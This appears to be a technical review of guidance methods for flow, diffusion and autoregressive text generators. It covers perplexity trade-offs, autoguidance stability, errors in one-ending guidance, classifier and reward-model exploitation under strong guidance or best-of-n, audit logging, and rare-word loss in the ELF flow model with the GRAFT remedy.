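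Text that scores well can still be poor. One eight-step sample for the topic of sport is recognisably about professional wrestling and has a perplexity of 85. It includes the sentence "The goal was that, only backstage or on to the other guy."

### How much of the lead comes from guidance

The flow already had the lowest perplexity before anyone steered it. Comparing the guided results at 1,024 steps with the unguided ones gives the cost of each kind of control:

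| Model | Unguided perplexity | Topic | Grammaticality | Sentiment | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 62.2 | +11% | −4% | +35% | +17% |
| Duo | 77.7 | +13% | +24% | +22% | +23% |
| MDLM | 105.2 | +9% | +1% | +13% | +18% |

On sentiment, guidance raised the flow's perplexity proportionally more than that of either discrete model. It also gave the flow more control, with a score of 0.940 compared with 0.867 for Duo and 0.614 for MDLM. Each model was tested at only one guidance strength, so it's impossible to tell how much the flow's perplexity would have risen at Duo's level of control, or whether stronger guidance would have brought Duo up to the flow's level. On the other three attributes, guidance raised the flow's perplexity proportionally less than Duo's and gave the flow more control.

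Some of the flow's advantage in unguided perplexity reflects its less varied text. Its unigram entropy was 5.33, compared with 5.55 for Duo and 5.63 for MDLM. Under the relation between entropy and perplexity that Pynadath and colleagues describe, a drop from 5.55 to 5.33 alone would lower Duo's perplexity from 77.7 to about 62, which is the flow's score. The same correction lowers MDLM's from 105 to about 78. The flow's text may therefore be more predictable than Duo's rather than more fluent. The guided results can't be checked this way because they don't include entropy, although the wrestling text had an entropy of 5.14 and a similar sample for safety had 5.26. Neither value suggests heavy repetition within a text, but they don't measure whether different texts resemble one another.

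The safety scores show why guided results should be compared with an unguided baseline. At two steps, the discrete models write almost random words, with perplexities near 900, yet the verifier scores them at about 0.83 for safety because meaningless text is rarely offensive. Every distilled discrete model scores between 0.83 and 0.85, whatever its perplexity, so this may be the score of unguided text. If so, guidance raised MDLM's perplexity by 18% at 1,024 steps without improving its safety, which scored 0.835. The flow model's 0.930 is a real but modest improvement.

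D-CBG may hardly have affected sentiment in the distilled models. At eight steps, MDLM's perplexity is between 117.0 and 117.5 for all four attributes, which suggests that the requested attribute made little difference to the text. The sentiment scores are 0.477 for MDLM and 0.506 for Duo, about what chance would give on a choice between positive and negative. With so few steps, D-CBG can be applied only a few times, and the model samples many tokens independently at each step.

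The flow's sentiment score at eight steps is 0.948, slightly higher than at 1,024. At four steps it is still 0.852, with a perplexity of 117.8 against 111.3 without guidance. This is the experiment's best evidence for looking ahead to finished text, because the flow controls sentiment with little loss of fluency where the discrete models fail. The fluency comparison in these rows is less informative, because even without guidance the discrete models' perplexity at two steps was 877 and 891, compared with 133 for the flow. The gap therefore mainly reflects how well each model works after distillation.

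The flow's higher rewards could also have several explanations, because the experiment changes the model's state, the guidance method and the classifier's training together. Both methods probably used gradients. With 1,024 positions and a vocabulary of 50,257, exact D-CBG would need about 51 million classifier scores per step, so Lee and colleagues almost certainly used its gradient approximation. In that case, the experiment compares applying a gradient to a continuous state with applying one to token probabilities. A cleaner test would use both methods on the same flow, whose denoiser already outputs token probabilities.

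D-CBG is also not the strongest baseline available. Lee and colleagues write that reward guidance for discrete diffusion requires a classifier trained across all noise levels, but EntRGi, by Tejaswi and colleagues, steers a discrete model with an existing reward model that was never trained on such noise. EntRGi or sequential Monte Carlo might have done better than D-CBG. And the result comes from the flow's developers, three of whom also co-wrote *How to Guide Your Flow*.

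*Discrete Flow Maps* (Potaptchik, Yim and colleagues, 2026) presents a very similar model. Its flow map also outputs token probabilities, and the paper lists steering and guidance during generation among its capabilities. This work supports the claim that flow maps can generate text in a few steps, but replicating the ranking would require comparing guidance in such a model with a method like D-CBG.

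### Stability at high guidance strength

Lee and colleagues also report that continuous guidance is much more stable at high strengths. They base this on autoguidance, which steers a model away from a deliberately weakened copy of itself. For a flow, the formula is

guided velocity = v_weak + η (v − v_weak)

With η = 1 this is the ordinary model, and larger values exaggerate whatever distinguishes it from the weak one. The weak copy here was the same network with 10% dropout, meaning that a random tenth of its internal signals were switched off. In the discrete models, the same operation acts on log-probabilities, which gives

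p_guided ∝ p_weak^(1−η) × p^η

Lee and colleagues varied η from 1 to 100 on models trained on the One Billion Word benchmark. At 1,024 steps, the flow's perplexity fell from 96.91 without guidance to 51.62 at η = 50, and the flow remained stable up to η = 100. Both discrete models broke down at η = 10 and above, with perplexities above 1,900 for Duo and above 1,750 for MDLM. Lee and colleagues suggest that large values of η magnify the discrete models' errors in combining words.

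Another, simpler cause may be that η = 10 is a far stronger setting in the second formula than in the first. Suppose the model and its weak copy both give "excellent" a probability of 0.6, but the model gives the absurd word "marsupial" 0.001 and the weak copy gives it 0.0005. With η = 10, the discrete formula leaves "excellent" at 0.6 and raises "marsupial" to 0.51 before rescaling, so the two words become almost equally likely. If the flow's denoiser gave the same probabilities, its formula would raise "marsupial" only to 0.0055, and to about 0.05 even at η = 100. An η range of 1 to 100 therefore covers a much wider range of strengths for the discrete models, so it would be fairer to compare each model's best result at any strength than to compare the models at equal η.

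The flow's improvement is also smaller than it looks, because its entropy fell from 4.29 to 4.00 between η = 1 and η = 50. By Pynadath and colleagues' relation, that drop in entropy alone would lower perplexity from about 97 to 73, which is roughly half of the observed reduction.

Autoguidance doesn't control attributes, since it uses neither a classifier nor a request. The ordinary model and its weakened copy differ mainly in text quality, so exaggerating the difference can improve the text in general but cannot make a review positive. The result suggests that a flow tolerates strong guidance, but it doesn't show that a classifier's gradient remains useful at high strength, because that gradient may point towards text that only the classifier scores highly.

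A DNA experiment by Schiff and colleagues is closer to attribute control. They used classifier-free guidance, which has the same algebra as discrete autoguidance, with one model that is given the requested species and one that isn't. A separate classifier checked whether the sequences matched the species. As the guidance strength rose from 1 to 3, the score of UDLM, the random-token model, rose from 0.91 to 0.94. MDLM's score rose from 0.88 to 0.91 and then fell to 0.78, and the autoregressive model's fell from 0.87 to 0.74. At least one discrete model can therefore benefit from stronger guidance on its token probabilities, though only over a modest range. But a classifier that could hardly tell UDLM's sequences from real DNA at strength 1 could do so easily at strength 3.

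### The missing autoregressive model

None of these experiments compares a guided flow with a strong autoregressive model. The guidance tests by Lee and colleagues include only diffusion and flow models. Those by Schiff and colleagues include autoregressive models, but those models generate molecules and DNA. The flow's lead over D-CBG therefore doesn't show that it beats logit-level steering in general.

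The omission matters because discrete diffusion models perform worse than autoregressive models in ordinary language modelling. On the One Billion Word benchmark, the autoregressive transformer has a perplexity of 22.32, while MDLM's is at most 27.04 and UDLM's at most 31.28. Lee and colleagues could not measure this perplexity for their flow without training an additional model, so they compared only the perplexity of generated text.

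Kim and Do's earlier experiment compared a continuous model, Diffusion-LM, with autoregressive models of the same size, and Diffusion-LM did worse than DExperts on sentiment, topic and toxicity. The new flow model may well be better than Diffusion-LM, but a fair test would compare it with DExperts on an autoregressive model of equal size and training, using the same external verifiers and a range of guidance strengths for both.

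## Why strong guidance degrades text or satisfies only the classifier

Raising the guidance strength usually improves control at first, but past some point it degrades the text or satisfies only the classifier. Suppose a user wants a positive restaurant review. A strongly guided model might write "excellent lovely excellent food great", which is positive but ungrammatical, because guidance has pushed the output too far from text to which the model assigns high probability. It might also write "The food was cold" and still get a high positivity score, because following the gradient has led to text that the classifier misclassifies. Perplexity can often detect the first failure, but detecting the second takes an external verifier or a human reader.

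### What ideal guidance would sample

Ideal guidance would sample the reward-tilted distribution, which is proportional to p(text) × exp(λ r(text)) at a guidance strength of λ. It is the best compromise between reward and faithfulness to the model, in the sense that it maximises

average reward − (1/λ) × KL divergence from the original model

This distribution still depends on the model's own probabilities. If one text is a million times less likely than another under the model, its reward must be 13.8/λ higher for the two to be equally likely under this distribution. At moderate strength, ideal guidance would therefore produce gibberish only if its reward were much higher than that of fluent text.

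Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, show that practical guidance misses this target even when the reward has no flaws. To hit it, a diffusion or flow model would have to follow the gradient

∇ log E[ exp(λ r(ending)) | current state ]

An ending is a finished sample, and E is the average over every ending the current state could still lead to. This average is generally intractable, so most systems draw only one or a few endings. With one ending, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves λ ∇ r(ending).

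This shortcut leaves out all the other endings, even though a half-noisy review might still turn out positive or negative. Ideal guidance pushes gently at first because later steps can still favour the positive endings. Guidance based on one ending pushes at every step as if that ending were already settled, so the total push is too large.

### A Gaussian example

The error has an exact size in a simple case. Suppose a model generates single numbers from a Gaussian distribution with variance v, and the reward is −(x − a)², which is highest at the target a. Let s = λv, the guidance strength times the variance. Dandapanthula and Boffi's formulas then give:

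- **Exact tilt:** the mean moves 2s/(1 + 2s) of the way to the target, and the variance becomes v/(1 + 2s).
- **One-ending guidance:** the mean moves √(πs) e⁻ˢ erfi(√s) of the way, and the variance becomes v e⁻²ˢ.

The function erfi is the imaginary error function, and erfi(1) is about 1.65. The table shows the results at three strengths.

| s | Exact: distance moved | Exact: variance kept | One ending: distance moved | One ending: variance kept |
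|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.08 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.26 | 0.002 |

With weak guidance the two methods nearly agree, but at s = 1 they differ clearly. The exact tilt moves the mean two thirds of the way to the target and keeps a third of the variance, while one-ending guidance overshoots the target and keeps a seventh. If the original mean is 0, the variance 1 and the target 3, the exact tilt has a mean of 2 and one-ending guidance a mean of 3.23. Under the original model, a sample at 3.23 is about 25 times less likely than one at 2. In a language model, the same error would produce texts that are too unlikely and too similar to one another. A better classifier would not prevent this, because the reward in the example is already perfect.

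Lowering the strength does not fix the problem either. At s = 0.44, one-ending guidance moves the mean the correct 0.67 of the way but keeps 0.41 of the variance instead of 0.33. Drawing more endings helps slowly, because the result with k endings can differ from the one-ending result by at most an amount proportional to √(log k). For example, doubling the limit for 8 endings requires 4,096 endings.

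Dandapanthula and Boffi instead propose reward damping, which changes the strength over time:

λₜ = λ / (1 + 2λuₜ), with uₜ = v(1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²v)

Here uₜ is the variance of the endpoints still possible at time t, which falls to zero as generation finishes. With λ and v both equal to 1, the strength is a third of its full value at the start, half at the midpoint and 98% at t = 0.9. For a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, this strength gives exactly the right guidance without extra computation. For other distributions, v is unknown and the user has to tune it.

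FMRG contracts the distribution even more. By the formula of Huang and colleagues, it would keep only 0.2% of the variance when λ and v are both 1. They recommend early stopping, which guides the first part of the path and lets the model finish unguided. In their Gaussian example, stopping at t = 0.3 brought the variance close to that of the reward-tilted distribution. Damping also restores variance, but it makes guidance weakest at the beginning, which is the only part that early stopping guides.

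### Distant modes and best-of-n

Most distributions have several modes, or separate clusters of likely samples. Suppose half of a model's samples lie near −5 and half near 5, and the reward subtracts R from every negative number. The exact tilt puts a share of

1 / (1 + exp(−λR))

in the positive cluster, which is 95% when λR = 3. Guidance based on sampled endings leaves the share at 50%, whatever its strength and however many endings it draws, because the reward is flat everywhere except at zero and its gradient is zero.

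A smooth reward provides a gradient, and in Dandapanthula and Boffi's simulation it moved some samples to the better cluster. But a sampled ending usually lies in the cluster the current state is already heading for, so a distant cluster has almost no influence, however high its reward. Exact guidance, by contrast, averages exp(λr) over all endings, so a few endings with very high rewards can dominate. If something similar happens in text, guiding a model that is heading towards a review of a bad meal may produce a kinder description of that meal, when a review of a good meal would be the better solution.

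Best-of-n sampling partly compensates for this. It generates n samples from different starting noise and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the example, the probability of landing in the positive cluster rises to 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or 94% for four samples and 99.6% for eight. With λR = 3, eight samples overshoot the 95% that the exact tilt requires, so n acts as a second guidance strength.

A test on images suggests selection can matter more than guidance. Dandapanthula and Boffi prompted FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter image generator, for a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER". A second model estimated the probability that the sign was legible, and that estimate also served as the reward.

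| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
| One-ending guidance | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Damped guidance | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

Ordinary guidance lowered even the score it was supposed to raise. Damping raised it, but choosing the best of 16 images nearly eliminated the differences between methods. The estimates come from only 20 images per method, and no external verifier checked them. Other examples show damping at its best. When the reward favored blueness, ordinary guidance dropped the artist from a picture of an artist by candlelight, while damped guidance kept both the artist and the warm light.

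All of these experiments used toy distributions or images. The exact formulas assume Gaussian clusters, and those for the shift and variance also assume a quadratic reward. These results prove that a perfect reward doesn't make practical guidance accurate, but they don't show how large the error is in text.

### Too much guidance in text

The best direct evidence from continuous text models concerns classifier-free guidance. Buzzard (2025), in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, trained a small model to paraphrase questions by denoising word vectors. At each step, the guided prediction is

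u + s(c − u)

where c is the model's prediction given the original question, u is its prediction without it, and s is the guidance strength. Quality, measured by overlap with reference paraphrases, improved as s rose above 1, peaked at 2.5 and then fell.

Buzzard's explanation is specific to text. Towards the end of denoising, c and u often lie very close to the same word's vector, so the difference between them is mostly error, which strong guidance magnifies. With s fixed at 2.5, the final predictions stayed unusually far from any real word. Reducing the strength linearly to zero brought them as close to real words as in unguided generation. It also allowed a higher starting strength of 4 and gave a better peak score.

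Text may therefore need less guidance at the end, where guidance is strongest under reward damping. The two schedules correct different errors, because damping accounts for outcomes that are still undecided, while Buzzard's schedule avoids magnifying small errors around a chosen word. Classifier guidance in text might need a schedule that is weak at both ends, but neither study tested one.

Buzzard also found that rounding c and u to real words before combining them gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than rounding the combined prediction. Strong guidance can push the combined vector so far from every word that rounding it to the nearest one changes it unpredictably.

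Strong guidance also degrades text in discrete models. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) measured classifier-free guidance on a masked diffusion model, where a weight of 0 means no guidance. Gentle guidance improved fluency. Perplexity was lowest at a weight of 0.5 on all seven tasks, and for sentiment it fell from 84 without guidance to 31. At a weight of 4, perplexity was 3.6 to 11.2 times its minimum, and success rates had also fallen on most tasks because the model overshot the request. Together with the collapse of discrete autoguidance in Lee and colleagues' tests, these results show that applying guidance to token probabilities does not make high strengths safe.

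### How a gradient can fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input with a change that people would ignore but that reverses a classifier's decision. Gradients are efficient for finding these inputs because they combine many tiny changes that all push the score in the same direction.

Diffusion-LM represents a restaurant review with 1,024 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by 1 shifts the classifier's log-odds by 0.5, upwards for some numbers and downwards for others. The gradient gives the right direction for each number, so moving every number by only 0.01 adds

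1,024 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5.12

to the log-odds. This raises the estimated probability of a positive review from 50% to 99.4%. Yet a change of 0.01 would probably not alter which word is nearest to any of the vectors, so rounding would produce exactly the same review. The next denoising step may remove the change as noise, but guidance can then add it again.

Stronger guidance changes words. The new words may make the review positive, or they may only be words that the classifier scores too highly. Rounding therefore removes embedding changes that are too small to change a word, but it doesn't correct for a classifier that has learned the wrong associations.

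Researchers have studied this problem mainly in images. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) raises the possibility that classifier guidance acts as an adversarial attack. If so, it could improve the standard measures of image quality without improving the images, because those measures also rely on a classifier. The paper's method achieved similar improvements in those measures without classifier gradients, so the scores can rise without an attack. This doesn't rule out an attack when the system does use a classifier.

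*GradCheck* (2024) compared classifier gradients at successive steps of image generation. An ordinary classifier's gradients pointed in almost unrelated directions for most of the process, as random vectors would. A classifier trained to resist adversarial changes gave more consistent gradients. The paper concludes that useful guidance needs gradients that are meaningful and stable from step to step.

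### Reward against an outside judge

The best test for exploitation in text is to optimize the reward more strongly and track the score from a judge that isn't used for guidance. Tejaswi and colleagues did this with EntRGi on Dream by varying the number of gradient updates at each denoising step. The table shows the guiding model's reward for the best of four responses, with the outside judge's score, from 1 to 5, in brackets.

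| Updates per step | RewardBench-2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.74 (4.27) | 2.34 (3.99) | 5.05 (4.09) |
| 2 | 4.07 (4.33) | 2.45 (3.98) | 5.44 (4.09) |
| 3 | 4.13 (4.25) | 2.72 (4.03) | 5.86 (4.12) |
| 4 | 4.55 (4.30) | 2.98 (3.95) | 6.06 (4.14) |
| 5 | 4.90 (4.29) | 2.70 (4.00) | 5.71 (4.05) |

On RewardBench-2, five updates raised the reward by almost a third compared with one update, but the judge's score hardly moved. The updates may have exploited the reward model without improving the text, or the judge may have been too coarse to detect real improvements, as its scores were already above 4 on that benchmark. The largest drop in the judge's scores from four updates to five is 0.09, on RM-Bench, so Tejaswi and colleagues overstate this evidence when they say the scores collapse after four updates. Human ratings could show whether readers see any improvement from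 the additional reward.

The first few updates do seem to help. Across three sizes of reward model and three benchmarks, EntRGi had a higher judge score than the best of four unguided responses in eight of nine comparisons, though usually by less than 0.1. The exception was RM-Bench with the smallest reward model, where EntRGi had a higher reward (4.49 against 4.09) but a slightly lower judge score (3.98 against 4.01). EntRGi's judge scores averaged 4.12 with the largest reward model and 4.04 with the smallest, which suggests that better reward models have fewer flaws for guidance to exploit.

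Selecting the best of several responses also contributes to these results. At a low sampling temperature, Dream's four unguided responses on RM-Bench were about equally good, with an average reward of 3.02 and a best of 3.05. Guidance made their quality vary more, so the best reward rose to 4.90 even though the average fell to 2.75. One-ending guidance reduces variety in the Gaussian example, so that example's results don't transfer directly to a discrete model whose tokens are still drawn at random.

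EntRGi's gradients change token probabilities, so these results concern gradients from a reward model rather than guidance of continuous states. For continuous models, the available evidence suggests that guidance did not exploit the classifier on a large scale at the strengths tested. Li and colleagues scored syntax on the finished words, after rounding had removed any changes that did not alter them, and Lee and colleagues' high sentiment scores came from an external verifier. But neither study shows how the guiding classifier's score and the outside score diverge as guidance gets stronger.

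Even an external verifier can mislead if a text can satisfy it by accident. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, for example, incoherent text received high safety scores. The verifier has to be used with a fluency measure, which also has limits. Dilip and colleagues show a guided sample that contains the phrase "more wealthy low-income families" despite having a perplexity of 25.2 and normal entropy.

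### Remedies for exploitation

Diffusion-LM and D-CBG train their classifiers on noisy inputs, which helps with ordinary noise but provides little protection against adversarial changes. If each of the 1,024 numbers in the earlier example moves by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel. The log-odds typically change by only about 0.16, enough to move a probability from 50% to 54%. A classifier trained on random noise will almost never encounter the one combination of changes that adds 5.12 to the log-odds.

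For each training example, **adversarial training** takes several gradient steps to find the small change that most increases the classifier's error, then trains the classifier to give the right answer anyway. According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), earlier work had shown that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its accuracy stays the same. This is possible because accuracy depends on the scores at the test examples, while the gradients depend on how the scores change around them. Adversarial training shapes the gradients directly, and they then tend to point towards features that people recognise.

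Image researchers have used robust classifiers for guidance since at least *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022). In *GradCheck*, the robust classifier was the one with meaningful gradients. For ordinary classifiers, the paper tries scoring a prediction of the clean image and smoothing the gradients over time, but it suggests that this stabilisation may damage gradients that are already good. All this evidence comes from images. In text, a small change to a vector has no visible effect until it changes a word, so it is less obvious which changes the classifier should learn to ignore.

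Huang and colleagues prove that if the data lie on a smooth surface within the continuous space, differentiating through the flow map removes any part of the reward's gradient that points off the surface. Flow map guidance would then remove adversarial changes that lead away from realistic samples. But finished texts are isolated points with no surface to move along, so for text this protection can only be approximate.

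A fluency term, such as the one in Diffusion-LM, helps keep the output close to the language model's distribution by penalizing unlikely text. This limits gibberish and some kinds of classifier exploitation, but it can't distinguish a fluent positive review from a fluent review that the classifier mislabels as positive.

Classifier-free guidance has no outside classifier to exploit, but Buzzard's results show that it can still damage text. Dilip and colleagues also do without one, getting a guidance direction by comparing the model's output with a weak prediction from its early layers. At equal entropy, this reduced one continuous model's perplexity from 38 to 23 with little additional computation. Like autoguidance, this method can't steer towards a particular sentiment.

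**Checking with held-out verifiers.** The user can score the text with an external verifier and set the guidance strength at the point where the score stops rising. This is probably the most practical remedy for text, because it works with any kind of guidance. It becomes less reliable if the verifier was trained on the same data as the guiding classifier and makes the same mistakes, or if the user tries so many settings that they end up optimizing for the verifier's score. None of these remedies prevents deliberate misuse, and Tejaswi and colleagues warn that better control could help people generate harmful text.

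### Exploitation without gradients

Steering at the logits also raises a classifier's score, so it can exploit the classifier's mistakes. Best-of-n is the simplest example, because it uses no gradient and never changes the model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to an auction in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. The more responses a system compares, the more likely it is to choose one that the reward model scores too highly.

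Suppose a reward model ranks reviews from 0 to 1, with every rank equally likely. A review's true quality equals its rank up to 0.9, but the top tenth consists of worthless reviews that happen to please the reward model. The average true quality of the best of n is then

n/(n + 1) × 0.9ⁿ⁺¹

It rises from 0.41 for one review to 0.49 for three, then falls to 0.29 for ten and almost zero for fifty, while the reward keeps rising.

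Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, average true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. Their theorem allows quality to improve throughout, decline throughout, or fall before it rises, although they describe a rise followed by a fall as inevitable. The outcome depends on how the reward's errors are distributed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) summarises related evidence that the gap between the reward and true quality grows predictably with how strongly the reward is optimised. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows this growth, but each round helps less than the last.

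Their remedy, HedgeTune, uses examples with known true quality to find the turning point and sets n accordingly. They also propose drawing n from a Poisson distribution for each request. If the rewards are uniformly distributed, the resulting distribution is within a KL divergence of 0.007 of the reward-tilted distribution, and the method needs no gradients. Selecting whole texts can therefore avoid most of the error in one-ending guidance, but it is still affected by every mistake in the reward.

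Selection has a limit that gradient guidance lacks. Best-of-n can make any text at most n times as likely as it was under the original model. If the model generates a particular piece of gibberish once in a million samples, best-of-16 will return it at most 16 times in a million, however high its classifier score.

Choosing among likely tokens gives a weaker guarantee. FUDGE's classifier reads only real words, so it can't be fooled by the tiny invisible changes that can fool a classifier of continuous states, and FUDGE's limit of 200 candidates excludes the least likely tokens. But each choice changes the context for the next one, and the effects multiply. If steering makes each of 14 tokens three times as likely, the whole review becomes 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million, times as likely. Steering can therefore produce a text that the model would almost never have generated otherwise, even if each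 word is plausible in its place.

DExperts degraded the text in Lovelace and colleagues' test. Its outputs had three times the perplexity of unsteered GPT-2's, even though DExperts also excludes the least likely tokens. The external verifier classified nearly all the outputs as positive, so the steering did more than satisfy DExperts' own small models.

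## What can be read and corrected word by word

Anyone auditing a steered text would want to know what the control changed, where, by how much, and how likely the text was without the change. Each method can record a different part of this. Before sampling each token, DExperts computes every candidate token's probability with and without the correction. It can save both, so a user can find where the correction degraded the text.

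| Method | What a log can hold | Size of the change | Likelihood without control |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE, DExperts | Token probabilities before and after, at each position | Exact | Exact |
| PPLM | Shifted activations, plus the same probabilities | Exact | Exact |
| D-CBG | Token probabilities before and after, at each position and step | Exact for each draw | A bound |
| Diffusion-LM | Displacements of the word vectors | A distance in vector space | A bound |
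| One-hot flow | Displacements of the state, plus predicted token probabilities | Exact for the predictions, not the text | An estimate |

### Logging a logit edit and a gradient

In the restaurant review, FUDGE's reweighting turned probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for "cold", "fine" and "superb" into 0.21, 0.52 and 0.28. The KL divergence between the two distributions measures the size of the edit:

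Σ q log(q/p) = −0.22 + 0.28 + 0.28 = 0.34 nats

Here p is the original probability, q is the steered one, and a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give. Banning "cold" outright would be a larger edit, at 0.92 nats. If the system then draws "superb", a reader can see from the log that steering made the word 2.8 times as likely. The product of these ratios over all the tokens is how many times as likely steering made the whole text, and the product of the original probabilities is the text's exact probability under the unsteered model. Systems that select among several texts have to log the rejected ones too, because selection changes the probabilities again.

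PPLM's log can be just as complete, even though PPLM uses gradients, because it still draws each token from known probabilities.

Diffusion-LM has no such draw until the end. A review consists of 1,024 numbers, and guidance updates them 600 times, so a full record contains 614,400 displacements, none of which refers to a word. It is still possible to measure the change. If guidance shifts the mean of a Gaussian denoising step by a vector δ, and the step's noise has variance σ², the KL divergence is

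‖δ‖² / (2σ²)

The expected total over all steps is an upper limit on how much guidance changed the distribution of finished texts. This limit can be very loose, because many paths round to the same text. If guidance moves each of the 1,024 numbers by 0.01 and σ is 0.2, the formula gives 1.28 nats, almost four times the figure for FUDGE's edit, though the shift may not change a single word. The formula doesn't work for a deterministic flow, whose steps contain no noise.

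### How likely was the text without guidance?

Diffusion-LM's average of 2.28 nats per token on restaurant reviews, or about 32 nats for 14 tokens, is only an upper limit on the negative log-probability. An auditor can use such a limit to show that a text had at least a certain probability under the unguided model. To blame the guidance, the auditor would need to show that the text was improbable, which an upper limit cannot establish.

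Newer estimators for flow models only partly solve this. Dilip and colleagues needed likelihoods for a flow model with 1.7 billion parameters, so that it could answer multiple-choice questions by choosing the likeliest answer. They start from a certified limit proposed by the model's developers:

−log p(text) ≤ E[ w(t) × CE(t) ] + CE(final readout), with w(t) = 2α′α / (1 − α)³

CE is the cross-entropy, the negative log-probability the model gives to the correct tokens. α is the share of clean text in the noisy mixture, and α′ is the rate at which it grows. If α rises evenly from 0 to 1, the weight w is 8 halfway through, 1,800 at t = 0.9 and almost 2 million at t = 0.99, so tiny errors near the end outweigh all others. The developers therefore leave out the weight. They also omit the last term, which is zero for a perfect denoiser.

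Guidance makes the final readout less reliable, so Dilip and colleagues restore that term for guided models:

score = −E[ guided CE(t) ] − guided CE(final readout)

With this score, guidance raised accuracy by 16.8 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and by 1.4 points on the harder SIQA. The score seems good enough for ranking answers to the same question. But the scores of all possible texts needn't correspond to probabilities that add up to 1, so an auditor can't use them to tell whether a text had a probability of one in a million or one in a billion. The guidance in this test also came from the model's own early layers, not from a classifier.

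Even certified upper limits on a text's negative log-probability, with and without guidance, would not measure the effect of guidance. If the limit is 30 nats without guidance and 35 with it, guidance may still have made the text more likely, because the true values can be below the limits.

### When no step chooses a word

The lack of a draw may also affect which words a model uses. In *GRAFT*, Yang and Pan (2026) studied ELF, a flow model that represents text as vectors from T5, a pretrained language model. ELF refines these vectors in about 32 steps and picks words only at the last one. Yang and Pan generated 1,000 unprompted texts at each of three model sizes and compared them with human text from ELF's training corpus. The table shows the share of words in each frequency band for the largest model, ELF-L (652 million parameters).

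| Frequency of the word in English | Human text | ELF-L | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 per million | 8.12% | 5.82% | 0.72 |
| 0.1 to 1 per million | 2.51% | 0.80% | 0.32 |
| Below 0.1 per million | 0.86% | 0.26% | 0.30 |
| Not in the dictionary | 0.66% | 1.35% | 2.05 |

ELF-L used the more common words at close to the human rate, so the deficit is confined to rare ones. In the rarest band, a model with 105 million parameters did no worse than ELF-L. But the share of moderately rare words rose with scale, from 3.14% in the smallest model to 5.82% in the largest, so a still larger model might close part of the gap.

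When ELF fails to produce a rare word, it often writes a more common one or invents a string. One of its news summaries reads "New Barcelona president Neyll has resigned", where "Neyll" is a made-up name. In a test on news summaries, 3.53% of ELF's proper nouns appeared in neither the article nor the dictionary, compared with 0.82% in summaries written by people. Translation was barely affected, because the model can copy rare words from the source.

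No sampler setting closed the gap. The overall rate of rare words stayed between 0.33 and 0.65 times the human rate across changes to the number of steps, the temperature, ELF's built-in guidance and the model size. When Yang and Pan changed only the decoding rule of a single GPT-2 model, its rate ranged from 0 when it always took the most probable token to 1.27 times the human rate when it sampled from the full distribution. Full sampling produced poor text, with 3% of the words not in the dictionary. A more sensible setting, which samples only from the tokens that make up the top 95% of the probability, reached 0.88 times the human rate with 1.2% non-words.

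Perplexity does not help detect the problem, because GPT-2 assigns low probability to rare words. When the smallest ELF model used 64 steps instead of 16, its perplexity improved from 44.5 to 19.0, although it repeated four-word sequences 12 times as often.

### How averaging removes rare words

ELF's denoiser is trained to minimise squared error, so when several words are possible, the best prediction is the average of their vectors, weighted by probability. Suppose "spicy" has a probability of 0.6 at some position and the rarer "piquant" has 0.4. Sampling from these probabilities would produce "piquant" four times in ten. But the average is closer to "spicy", and the next step starts from there, so "piquant" becomes even less likely.

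Yang and Pan first ruled out the final decoder as the cause. Given clean T5 vectors of human text, the decoder recovered all but one of 124,212 tokens. They then added noise to human text and compared the denoiser with the decoder on the same input. For words that occur 1 to 10 times per million, the denoiser got 21.9% wrong and the decoder 7.3%. For the most common words, the denoiser got 1.0% wrong and the decoder 0.7%.

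Whether the denoiser kept a rare word depended heavily on how probable the word's strongest competitor was. The denoiser lost 7% of rare words in the tenth of cases where the competitor was least probable, and 92% in the tenth where it was most probable.

These results fit the averaging account, but the denoiser's output is not simply an average of two words. It lies well off the line between the rare word and its competitor, and the competitor replaced the lost word only 31.8% of the time. The denoiser made extra errors on rare words only at lower noise levels, since both the denoiser and the decoder missed most rare words at higher levels.

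### Committing words and starting again

GRAFT, Yang and Pan's remedy, adds word choices to the frozen model without retraining it:

1. ELF starts from random noise and stops at an early point, where many positions still have several plausible words.
2. GRAFT reads the decoder's token probabilities. It looks for rare words that have a probability above 8% but are not the most probable choice, and commits up to eight of them.
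3. ELF starts again from the same noise, with the committed words in place from the first step.
4. After four such rounds, ELF runs to the end and writes the text around all the committed words.

A text of 1,024 tokens can therefore contain up to 32 committed words. Because ELF works with pieces of words, a committed word could merge with a leftover piece next to it, so GRAFT also fixes where the next word begins.

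The next table gives the rate of rare words as a multiple of the human rate. It includes LangFlow, an independently developed continuous model. Human text contains 1.14% non-words, a count that includes numbers and hyphenated words.

| Model | Rare words, unaided | Rare words, GRAFT | Non-words, unaided | Non-words, GRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELF, 105 million | 0.42 | 0.82 | 2.64% | 2.57% |
| ELF, 342 million | 0.48 | 1.01 | 1.97% | 3.11% |
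| ELF, 652 million | 0.64 | 1.10 | 2.67% | 2.88% |
| LangFlow | 0.77 | 1.03 | 3.28% | 3.79% |

LangFlow's result uses settings that Yang and Pan tuned on one random seed and tested on two others. With the untuned settings, LangFlow overshot to 1.25.

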